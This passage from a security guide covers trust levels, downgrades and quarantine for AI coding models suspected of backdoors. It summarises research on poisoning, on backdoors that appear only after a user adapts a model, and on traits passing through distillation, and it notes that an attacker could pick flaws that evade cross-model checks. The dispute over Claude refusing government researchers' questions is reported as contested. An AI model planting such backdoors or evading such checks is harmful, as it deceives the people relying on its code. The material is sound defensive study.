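A trust score applies to one artefact, but the doubt behind it usually concerns a model. Once the firm puts the probability that model B is compromised at 10%, it has to decide whether B may keep writing code, and whether the same doubt extends to models made from B. It records the decision as a *trust level*, which sets what one model version may do. A *downgrade* lowers the trust level of one version or of a whole *model family*, meaning versions linked by shared weights, shared training data or training on one another's outputs.

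### Four trust levels

| Trust level | New work the model may do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Anything | The firm's usual tests and review |
| Tightened | Anything except payments, logins and other sensitive code | Specialists examine a random sample every week, and nobody trains another model on the output |
| Suspended | None | Investigators may run the model on an isolated machine, and the firm keeps its weights and logs |
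| Withdrawn | None, permanently | The gateway blocks the version, and the firm keeps one sealed copy as evidence |

Suspending a model stops it from adding to the problem but costs the firm the work it would have done. Suspension is worthwhile if:

probability of compromise > cost of delaying one change ÷ (probability of harm if compromised × cost of a harmful change)

Suppose that delaying a change costs $200, a compromised B would harm 1% of its changes, and each harmful change would cost $100,000 (all illustrative). The threshold for suspending B is then a 200 ÷ (0.01 × 100,000), or 20%, probability that it is compromised. B's probability is 10%, so the firm should not suspend it altogether. For payment code, where a compromised B might harm 20% of changes, the threshold is 1%. The tightened level suits B because it bars B from payment code but lets it keep its other work. Model A stays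 at normal whether the firm uses the 0.1% estimate or the more cautious 0.56%.

The formula counts the cost of each harmful change separately. If B is compromised, about 100 harmful changes turn up together, which could cost more than 100 times as much as one. A firm with few people to repair them should therefore set a lower threshold. There is no similar formula for the boundary between normal and tightened, and the example firm simply sets it at 2%.

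The gateway should enforce the trust levels, because it can reject requests for a suspended model. A level recorded only in a policy document works only if every developer has read it.

### Imposing and confirming a downgrade

CoSAI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, has an AI engineer carry it out and has legal staff consulted. It also advises organisations to settle beforehand who may disable a model or go back to an earlier one. The example firm uses this procedure, with illustrative time limits:

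1. Any security engineer on duty may impose a provisional downgrade at once, up to suspension. The engineer records the evidence and the exact model version.
2. The incident commander tells all developers which version has changed level, why, since when, which model to use instead and when the downgrade will lapse. If the evidence includes a working trigger, the firm sends it to the model's provider but leaves it out of the announcement, since anyone who knows the trigger can use it.
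3. Within 72 hours, a panel of three confirms, changes or cancels the downgrade. One member comes from security, one from a team that relies on the model, and one from neither. The engineer who imposed the downgrade presents the evidence but doesn't vote.
4. The panel may extend the deadline once, by seven days, if a named test is still running.
5. If the panel reaches no decision, a suspension lapses to tightened, and a tightened level lapses to normal after a further 14 days.

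A mistaken three-day suspension of B would cost about $22,000 and delay about 110 changes, since B writes roughly 37 a day. That cost is low enough to let one engineer decide on a suspension, but the suspension should have a time limit. Without one, suspensions would tend to accumulate, because a manager who lifts one takes the blame if something goes wrong. But if the model automatically returned to full use when its suspension expired, an overworked panel could restore a compromised model by doing nothing.

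Only the panel may withdraw a model. A confirmed downgrade does not lapse, but the panel reviews it every 30 days.

### Switching rules from industrial inspection

ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting goods in batches, has rules for moving a supplier between levels of inspection. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample has too many defects. After two rejections in five or fewer consecutive batches, the inspector tightens the criteria. The inspector returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. If total rejections under tightened inspection reach five, the inspector stops accepting the goods until the supplier has dealt with the cause, and then resumes at the tightened level.

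The firm can treat each week's 250 or so changes from B as a batch. Suppose specialists examine 50 of them for exploitable flaws of any kind and reject the week if they find more than five. The chances of a downgrade depend on how common flaws are:

| Changes with a flaw | Chance of rejecting one week | Chance of two or more rejections in five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary rate) | 3.8% | 1.3% |
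| 10% (general decline) | 38% | 63% |
| 5.85% (ordinary rate plus a backdoor triggered in 1% of changes) | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rules work well if an update has made all of B's work worse, but they would probably miss the backdoor because it adds so few flaws to the total. The rule for relaxing inspection after five good batches is riskier still. Such a run shows that a factory has repaired a faulty machine, but a backdoored model will pass any number of batches if its trigger doesn't occur.

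The firm therefore uses the switching rules for ordinary defects and adds two rules for suspected compromise. It suspends the model as soon as one planted flaw is confirmed, and good batches alone never end a downgrade for suspected compromise. The firm also restarts the count whenever the model version changes, since the ISO rules are meant for a continuing series from the same process.

### How far distrust spreads

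Which other models share B's problem depends on where the compromise entered. If somebody poisoned the publisher's training data, every version built on that training is suspect, and so are other models trained on the same data. If somebody altered the finished weights, as with Lazarus, the damage is in that file and anything made from it, but not in earlier releases. If somebody swapped the weights on the firm's own server, everyone else's copies of B are unaffected.

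Early in an investigation, nobody knows which of these happened, so the firm needs a default for each kind of related model. An exact copy is the easiest case, because a file with the same hash is the same model, whatever its name.

A *quantised* copy stores the model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantising changes the hash but is not designed to remove a backdoor, so when the firm lowers its trust in the original, it should lower the copy to the same level. Good behaviour at full precision does not establish that a quantised copy is safe, because Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but writes insecure code once a user quantises it. A *merge* combines the weights of several models, such as by averaging them. Merging may dilute a backdoor or preserve it, so the firm should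 give a merge the level of its least trusted parent until tests justify a higher one.

A *fine-tune* is a model trained further for a particular purpose. Further training is a poor way to remove a backdoor. It failed to remove the one in Tran and colleagues' smaller poisoned model, and Banerjee cites work by the AI developer Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until a user adapts the model

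Even if a model passes a backdoor test, models adapted from it may not be safe. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in image classifiers that activates only if the image contains a trigger and the user has adapted the model to a new task. The adaptation method, visual prompt learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to place around each image so that the model sorts images into new categories. The attacker learns a similar border in advance, then trains the model to misclassify images that have both a border and the trigger, a small white square.

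After adaptation to a standard set of small photographs, one poisoned model labelled 98.66% of images containing the trigger, a white square, as cars, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 0.10% of cases, the same as in a clean model. The attacker did not need the user's own data, since the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time with a different set of similar photographs. It still succeeded 79.26% of the time with a set of faces, but the adapted model was only 11.50% accurate on its ten categories, so a user would have discarded it.

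The researchers tried six published defences, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Two classified all six poisoned models as clean. Another detected the largest models but missed most of the others, and a fourth suppressed the backdoor only by making the model perform too poorly to use.

The poisoned models differed from clean ones in ordinary use. The model with the 98.66% success rate was 72.03% accurate on its original task, about four percentage points below the clean version. On the new task, it was 91.04% accurate, compared with 51.58% for the clean version, because the attack had included training on that task. A user with both versions could have noticed the gap, but few people would suspect a model because it performed unusually well.

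Help Net Security notes that nobody has found this attack in a deployed system, and that it requires the user to follow the provider's instructions for matching old categories to new ones. *BadBone* does not show that such a backdoor would survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the adaptation it studies keeps them fixed. But it does show that a scan done before adaptation can miss behaviour that appears afterwards, so the firm should scan the adapted model it will use.

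### Traits that pass through training data

Another way to make a new model from an old one is *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student may also pick up traits its maker didn't intend, through data that seems unrelated to them. This is called *subliminal learning*. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a teacher told to prefer owls wrote number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. He adds that this works only if both models share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives the same condition and cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student this way.

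The condition would be convenient for the firm, which could then limit its distrust to B's family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some support for it. The paper attributes the effect to patterns specific to each model, which work less reliably on another model's output.

But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the trait can pass between model families. They gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and how many percentage points more likely those students were to name it than their matched controls.

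| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between families does occur in these experiments, but it is much rarer and usually slight. The largest increases are a reason not to dismiss it.

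The difference mostly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The pairs included models of different sizes within one family as well as models from different families. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base. Companies often distil models this way because the probabilities contain more information than the text.

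These results cover preferences for animals and a few trees and colours. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and some of the strongest transfer between models came after training so long that it damaged the students' command of language. The table is therefore not a sound basis for estimating percentages for backdoors in coding models.

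Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, although in a much smaller model.

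Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before any training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% without a system prompt. A test without a system prompt could miss an inherited trait, so the firm has reason to test a model with the prompts its developers use.

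The argument about shared base models concerns only hidden signals. A model from any family can learn from visible examples of bad code. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If B is compromised, about 100 of its 10,000 recorded changes are harmful. The finding does not show that a smaller number is safe, so the firm should not train a new model on B's code while B is under suspicion.

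### A fine-tune of model B

On this basis, the firm sets a starting trust level for each relative of a suspended model. These levels are judgements, and those in the lower rows have the weakest support because the evidence for them comes from small models and harmless traits.

| Relative of a suspended model | Starting level | Evidence that would justify a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or quantised copy | Suspended | The original is cleared |
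| Fine-tune or merge | Suspended | Its maker took the weights before the tampering |
| Student trained on the model's probabilities | Suspended | Tests of the student itself, with its normal prompts |
| Model trained on the outputs, same base | Tightened | The outputs make up very little of the training data, and tests find nothing |
| Model trained on the outputs, different base | Tightened | A search of the outputs finds no planted flaws |

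The firm applies the last two rows only when somebody deliberately trained a model on B's outputs. Public code now contains the output of many models, so lowering trust in every model with any of B's output in its training data would affect nearly all models.

The firm has a fine-tune of B that writes configuration files for its servers. It made the fine-tune in April from the publisher's file, and the running copy of B has always matched the publisher's hash, which rules out a swap on the firm's server. If B has a fault, it came from the publisher's training data or from a change to the finished weights, and the fine-tune would have inherited it in either case.

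Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor in B has an 80% chance of surviving the extra training. The fine-tune then has an 8% chance of inheriting a backdoor from B, and about a 9% chance of having one from either source if its own training data add a 1% risk. The firm therefore puts the fine-tune at the tightened level along with B. This rules out much of the fine-tune's work, because server configurations often control logins.

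A clean scan of B would not show that the fine-tune is clean, for the reason *BadBone* illustrates, so the firm scans the fine-tune separately and tests it with the system prompt it uses every day. If investigators later find that somebody altered the publisher's file in June, the firm can restore its normal level of trust in the April fine-tune, provided it kept the hash of the file it started from.

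### Complete removal and date cut-offs

Browser makers have faced a similar decision about suppliers whose products were widely used. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, and each browser has a list of authorities it accepts.

In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Somebody used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Investigators could not be sure they had found every fraudulent certificate, so browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones on which much of the Dutch government's online business depended. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, at first exempted the government's certificates, then dropped the exemption as it learned more about the break-in. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

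Google treated Entrust, another certificate authority, more gently in 2024. Entrust had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to make promised improvements, but nobody had broken into its systems. Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Entrust issued after a cutoff date in November 2024 but kept accepting older ones until they expired.

For a model, complete removal is appropriate when the compromise has no known beginning, as with poisoned training data, because every artefact from the affected version is then suspect, however old. It is also appropriate when the attacker could have altered the firm's records, because the firm can no longer tell which outputs came from the model.

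A date cut-off fits a compromise that began at a known moment. If the server's hash check passed on 3 June and failed on 4 June, the firm can keep trusting what B wrote before the last good check. A cut-off also fits a supplier whose practices have worsened without any sign of tampering, such as one that stops publishing dated model identifiers.

The cut-off is only as reliable as the timestamps it relies on. A certificate authority could backdate its own certificates, so Chrome uses the timestamp from a public log instead. The firm uses its gateway's clock for the same reason.

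Google could wait for Entrust's old certificates to expire, which took no more than about 13 months. Code from a distrusted model stays in use until somebody replaces it so, compared with certificates, a cut-off needs firmer evidence that the earlier output is sound.

### Exclusion on grounds of origin or policy

An organisation may also refuse a model that nobody has shown to be compromised. In early 2025, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them, and Italy's data-protection authority blocked the company's app. The main arguments were that users' data went to China and that Chinese law can compel companies to assist the state. China's foreign ministry replied that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, and objected to mixing politics with trade and technology.

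Neither position settles the firm's question. Running DeepSeek's open weights on its own server would largely remove the firm's worry about data, but not a worry about how DeepSeek trained the model. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 add to the worry about training, though they don't show any intent.

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is even further from a case of model compromise. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes in March 2026.

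The government argues that a supplier able to limit what a model does could endanger military operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

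Anthropic replied that the law is about sabotage and malicious manipulation, which the department had not found, and that the government was punishing it for its public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

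The courts have split over the two designations. In August, a federal court in California struck down one, ruling that it fell outside the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's speech, had caused the exclusion, and that the statute behind this designation does not require malicious intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found the department had skipped mandatory steps before the exclusion, but considered the error harmless.

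Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The second designation and the California court's injunction against the first were both still in force at that point.

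Whoever wins, the dispute is about who controls a model's permitted uses, and the government did not need to show a secret or unauthorised change to Claude. A firm that lowered Claude's trust level in response would start checking old code for planted flaws because of a contract disagreement. The firm should instead record an exclusion, such as "not for Defense Department contracts", in a separate field with the legal basis and the date. It can then lift the exclusion when the law or the policy changes, without any technical test.

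Good provenance records also help with reporting. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly, in government work. A firm with 16,000 unrecorded changes would struggle to do this.

An exclusion can still be weak evidence of compromise, because the government may know something it has not published. The firm may raise its estimate of the probability of compromise a little, but it should record that it has done so, or someone may later mistake the same suspicion for an independent finding.

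### False accusations and wrong downgrades

If an accusation is enough to suspend a model, a competitor can disable it without breaking into anything. The competitor could send an anonymous report, or publish a jailbreak as if it were a planted trigger. It could also plant adversarial suggestions, like those described in Nong and colleagues' survey, in the software issues assigned to model A. That could make A fail two weekly inspections and set off the switching rules.

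The firm should finish testing a reported trigger before it confirms a downgrade. When a week's batch fails, it should look at the stored prompts. An anonymous report without checkable details should lead to an investigation at most. The provider should see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the panel votes, unless the firm suspects the provider.

A wrong downgrade causes harm as well as delay if the replacement is worse. Suppose a hoax persuades the firm to suspend A and give its work, about 1,560 changes a month, to B. If each change by A has a 0.001% chance of being harmful and each change by B has a 0.1% chance, the switch raises the expected number of harmful changes from about 0.016 a month to about 1.6, a 100-fold increase. An attacker who had compromised B might invent the hoax to move the work to B. If B is the only alternative, suspending A makes sense only when the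 evidence puts A's probability of compromise above B's, which is 10%.

A firm with only one usable model has an even harder choice, because suspending that model stops all its AI-assisted work. People who depend on the model will press for exceptions, as the Dutch government did with DigiNotar. Leaving a supplier takes time, even for an organisation that calls the matter urgent. The Defense Department designated Anthropic on 3 March and set a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months later, to end all work involving the company.

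CoSAI suggests rolling back to a prior model to contain an incident. That works if the older version predates the compromise, but not if both versions were trained on the same poisoned data. The remedy is to keep a second model in regular use, from a different family and preferably a different publisher.

### Evidence for reinstatement

On the day it confirms a downgrade, the panel should write down what would restore trust in the model. If it waits, people who want the model back will help choose the test, knowing which tests it is likely to pass.

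After a hash mismatch, the firm needs to explain how the file changed, prevent it from changing that way again, reload the publisher's weights and check the hash. If the cause was innocent, such as a colleague compressing the file and forgetting to update the reference hash, B can return to normal the same day.

After a confirmed backdoor, the affected version should never return to use. Any replacement the publisher releases counts as a new version and starts at the tightened level. CoSAI recommends rebuilding or retraining from a trusted baseline and validating the result before full use. The firm should ask for evidence that the baseline predates the tampering, because training the compromised version a little longer may not remove the backdoor.

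Model B is a harder case because the evidence against it is an alarm and a difference in defect rates, and both may be unrelated to tampering. The panel's two conditions are that the firm repeats the payment test on the model B was made from, and that specialists examine B's payment code closely enough to recognise any planted flaw.

Suppose a compromised B would plant a flaw in 20% of payment changes. Finding no planted flaw in 14 randomly chosen changes would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.8^14, or about 0.04. This would lower the probability that B has such a backdoor from 10% to about 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold for payment code. If a compromised B would plant a flaw in only 1% of payment changes, reaching the same probability would require about 300 changes without one. The panel chooses 300 because it has no good evidence for the 20% figure.

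If B passes, it returns to payment code with the weekly inspections still in place, and the panel records which kinds of backdoor the examination could have found.

For a hosted model, the firm must rely on the provider's account. It should ask for the cause, the dates and versions affected, and confirmation from an outside examiner who had access to the model. It also needs a new dated identifier for the repaired version, because the gateway could not separate the repaired version's output from the compromised version's if both used the same identifier.

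## Deciding when to hold an artefact back

Model B's downgrade limits what it may write from now on, but about 400 of its finished changes are already waiting to be merged. Changes from model A and changes with no record are in the same queue. The firm must decide which to merge and which to quarantine.

### What quarantine requires

Until 2024, PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, had no quarantine. When somebody reported a malicious project, an administrator could leave it up or delete it, and deletion was very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a new state between the two. Nobody can install a quarantined project with the normal tools, and its owner can't change it. The owner, security researchers and administrators can see its status, and an administrator can restore or delete it. PyPI could already "yank" a faulty release, but that is more like a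 warning, because installers can still fetch the release.

The firm sets similar conditions for its own quarantine:

- The firm keeps the exact file, its hash and its provenance record, and nobody can edit them.
- Nobody can merge or install the artefact, or run it outside an isolated test machine.
- No other model receives it, either as training data or as context for a task.
- One named person owns the decision and has a deadline for making it.

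The firm should keep held artefacts in a sealed archive, not in a folder on a developer's machine, because opening a folder can be enough to run malicious code. In the June 2026 attack on one of Microsoft's code repositories, planted configuration files could start the attacker's program as soon as a developer opened the folder in the VS Code editor. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, warns that cloning the repository was safe but opening it was not. An archive also keeps held artefacts away from coding agents, which read neighbouring files and could copy a flaw from a held change into a new one.

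Between August and December 2024, PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI forbids, and its owner corrected it when asked. Nearly everything in PyPI's quarantine deserved deletion because administrators were acting on reports of malware in particular files. In the firm's quarantine, by contrast, 999 of every 1,000 changes held at a trust score of 0.1% would be harmless, so releasing a change has to be as easy as holding it.

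### The holding rule

Holding an artefact is worthwhile if:

probability of harm × share of harm the checks would catch × loss > cost of holding

The left-hand side is the expected saving. The probability of harm is the artefact's trust score. The share includes only harm that the firm's usual tests and review would miss, and the loss is the damage a harmful artefact would do in use.

Suppose a planted flaw in the checkout page would cost $2 million, and the extra checks would catch half of such flaws. Holding a change costs $300 ($200 for a two-day delay and $100 for the checks). The table compares this case with a flaw in an internal reporting tool that would cost $20,000. All figures are illustrative.

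| Source of the change | Trust score | Saving with a $2 million loss | Saving with a $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001% | $10: release | $0.10: release |
| No record | about 0.042% | about $416: hold | about $4: release |
| Model B | 0.1% | $1,000: hold | $10: release |

For the checkout page, the firm should hold any change with a score above 0.03%, which is $300 ÷ (0.5 × $2 million). A's change is well below this. Even with the cautious 0.56% probability that A is compromised, holding the change would save only $56. The decision on the unrecorded change is close. If a compromised model would harm 0.5% of its changes instead of 1%, the saving would drop to $208 and the firm should release it.

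Few of B's changes could do $2 million of damage. When deciding whether to suspend B, the firm used an average loss of $100,000. At that figure, holding one of B's changes would save $50. Most changes therefore pass, and the quarantine stays small enough for someone to review.

Poor checks can lead the rule to favour releasing a change even though it is no safer than before. If the checks would catch only a tenth of planted flaws, holding B's checkout change would save only $200, and the firm would release it. The rule also leaves out the option of replacing the change. Releasing B's change without checks carries an expected loss of $2,000, which falls to $20 if A rewrites it. At a cost of $800 for rewriting and reviewing, replacement gains the firm $1,180, compared with $700 for holding the change and using the better checks. Replacement may well be the best choice for forty lines of code,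 but it would be a poor one for work that took a team a month.

### When correlated harm justifies a wider hold

Suppose all 400 of B's waiting changes are low-stakes, with a loss of $20,000 each. Holding them one by one would save $4,000 in total and cost $120,000, so the firm should release them all.

About four of the 400 are harmful if B is compromised, though, and none are if it is sound. This correlation does not by itself change the answer. With a 10% chance of compromise, four losses of $20,000 each and checks that catch half the harm, the checks still prevent an expected loss of only $4,000.

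The answer changes if four flaws together would cost much more than four separate ones. An attacker who put the same flaw into four products can exploit all four on the same night, when the firm has only enough people to repair one. If the combined loss were $4 million, holding all 400 changes would save $200,000, which is more than the $120,000 cost. Holding them breaks even at a combined loss of $2.4 million. This assumes that the checks would catch either all four flaws or none, which is reasonable if the flaws are copies of one another.

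A single investigation of B can also replace 400 separate checks. If specialists could settle the matter in two days by examining a sample of B's work, the delay would cost the firm $80,000, in addition to the cost of the examination.

PyPI used a wider hold of this sort during a wave of malicious uploads. It blocked all new projects and new user accounts for about ten hours, according to The Record's *Popular PyPI site for developers temporarily blocks functions due to malware campaign*. This meant the administrators did not have to judge each new project while the uploads were arriving, and the hold was tolerable because it ended the next morning.

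### Gates and defaults for different artefacts

A *gate* is the point that an artefact must pass before anyone can use it. The firm needs one for each type of artefact, and a default for when the source model is in doubt.

| Artefact | Gate | Default | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Merging into the main branch | Apply the holding rule to each change | Static analysis, attacks on an isolated copy, comparison with another model's version |
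| Dependencies (outside packages that a model chose) | The firm's own package store | Hold versions that the firm has not used before | Correct name and publisher, malware scan, expected repository and branch in the attestation |
| Infrastructure settings | The deployment tool | Hold | Trial run that lists every change, search for wider permissions and newly opened ports |
| Training data | Entry to the training set | Hold the whole batch | Search for repeated strings and planted flaws, trial training of a small model |
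| Model weights | Loading on the model server | Hold | Hash and signature, backdoor scan, tests with the firm's own prompts |
| Agent skills | The folder from which agents load instructions | Hold | Reading as plain text, then a run with fake credentials |
| Documents | Publication, or use by another model | Release to human readers, hold from agents | Checking facts and links, search for hidden text |

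The defaults reflect how far the harm could spread and how easily the firm could undo it. The firm can revert a change to one web page in minutes, but one bad permission setting can expose every server. Training data is even harder to fix, because deleting bad examples does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

Checking a random sample of a batch of training data is a poor substitute for holding back the whole batch. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If those 250 were in a batch of a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 22% chance of including any of them.

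Firms can automate some of these gates. Cloudsmith, which sells package storage, gives an example rule that quarantines any version of the h11 package older than 0.16.0. A similar rule could quarantine any artefact whose record names a suspended model.

### Checks during quarantine

Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, is the check that requires the fewest resources. Held changes have usually passed the firm's normal scanner already, so using a different scanner or stricter settings will add more than repeating the same scan.

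The firm can also run the artefact on an isolated machine with fake credentials and no internet access, and record every file it opens and every connection it attempts. The discount field has no reason to contact an outside server, so a single attempt would justify rejecting the change. He and Yu propose enforcing such limits after release as well, using a monitor that runs outside the generated code and signs a record of each violation, but they have not tested this.

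A missing input check has no effect on an isolated machine until somebody exploits it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote server applications for 28 tasks, and a benchmark called BaxBench ran functional tests and then real exploits against them. Of the 26 applications that passed the functional tests, nine were vulnerable to at least one exploit. This suggests how much attacks can add to ordinary tests, but the sample is small and the flaws were ordinary mistakes, so the result does not show what share of planted flaws the same attacks would find.

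An application can also survive the exploits because some of them never ran properly. Some security tests did not finish for 5 of the 28 applications. That number rose to 10 when Farinha added security requirements to the prompt, because the stricter applications rejected the input the exploits needed. The firm should record such cases as untested rather than passed.

### Comparing a change with another model's version

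McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes using unrelated models to check one another. Several models write code for the same request. Each of the others then calculates how probable every token of a solution is, given the tokens before it:

fit of a solution = average, over the other models, of the mean log-probability per token

McDanel selects the solution with the best fit. If only B is compromised and inserts something strange, the other models should assign those tokens a low probability.

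McDanel does not test the proposal and acknowledges two assumptions. The models must have different origins, and the malicious part must be fairly large, because the score is an average over the whole solution. In a 400-token change with a mean log-probability of −0.5, a planted flaw of six tokens at −5 each would lower the mean only to about −0.57, and two sound solutions could easily differ by more than that. Looking at the least probable lines instead of the average would help with an inserted flaw, but not with a missing check, which leaves no improbable tokens.

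The firm could instead run both versions on the same inputs. If A's discount field rejects malicious text that B's accepts, a reviewer can find out why. This can expose an omission unless both models make the same mistake.

### How often models make the same mistake

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had five agent systems with 23 models write the same missile-defence program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

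Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one program with 10,469 failures, so outvoting it explains much of the improvement. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419 failures. Comparison is therefore good at exposing a program that goes wrong alone, as one from a compromised B might, but it often misses errors that the models share.

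Asking B to write the change again would add little. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where many security flaws occur.

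Disagreement may also come from errors in the other model's output. In the same study, which included some small and old models, 41% of solutions failed basic tests. The firm should discard any regenerated version that fails its own tests before comparing the rest.

Unrelated models can be hard to identify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A different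 brand name is therefore weak evidence that a second model is independent of B.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A firm that investigates any disagreement instead of following the majority would miss fewer errors but have many more false alarms.

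All four studies measured unintentional mistakes. A flaw that only B introduces should stand out when its output is compared with that of other models, but an attacker who expects this comparison could choose a flaw that other models often introduce by accident.

The firm should therefore measure the share of planted flaws that its checks catch. It could plant 40 flaws in harmless changes on an isolated copy of its code. If the checks catch 20, the true share is probably between about 35% and 65%. At 35%, holding the unrecorded checkout change would save about $291, just below the $300 cost. The firm would also learn little about flaws unlike the ones it planted.

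### Waiting periods for new packages

Waiting before installing an outside package can itself be a check. Since 2025, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a setting that blocks any version younger than a chosen age. According to Kurmi's timeline of an earlier attack on Microsoft's durabletask package, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions to PyPI between 16:19 and 16:54 on 19 May 2026. Somebody reported them at 17:54, and Microsoft confirmed their withdrawal ten minutes later. A firm that waited one day before installing new versions would have avoided all three.

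Such a firm relies on other people to find the problem first, either by installing the package or by scanning new uploads. If every firm waited a day, only scanning would help. Waiting also delays security patches, so the firm needs an exception for versions that fix a known vulnerability.

An attacker might try to get round a waiting period by adding a malicious file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. It introduced the rule to protect long-stable releases from attackers with stolen publishing credentials, and says it knows of no case of anyone using this route.

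The firm learns little by holding back its own changes, because nobody outside is examining them. Waiting makes sense only if the firm expects news about the source model, such as a provider's report due on Friday.

### Automatic holds and the GitHub takedown

An automatic hold works at night and at weekends, when few people are available to act. At the end of 2024, PyPI had one full-time security employee and was considering automatic quarantine based on reports. Two reports would be enough if at least one came from a vetted researcher. Reports from ordinary users alone would never be enough, so a group of hoaxers could not take down a rival's project.

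On 5 June 2026, GitHub imposed a much larger hold, disabling 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Somebody had used a contributor's compromised account to add the malicious configuration files to one of them. Kurmi infers from the timestamps that the takedown was automated. According to Techzine's *Microsoft investigates malware in GitHub repos*, Microsoft says it deliberately took the repositories offline while it investigated. Both accounts may be right, since Microsoft owns GitHub and a person could have started an automated process.

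It is also unclear how many of the repositories contained malware. The Hacker News (2026) describes all 73 projects as compromised, while Kurmi documents one malicious commit in one repository. If Kurmi's account is complete, most of the repositories were taken down as a precaution.

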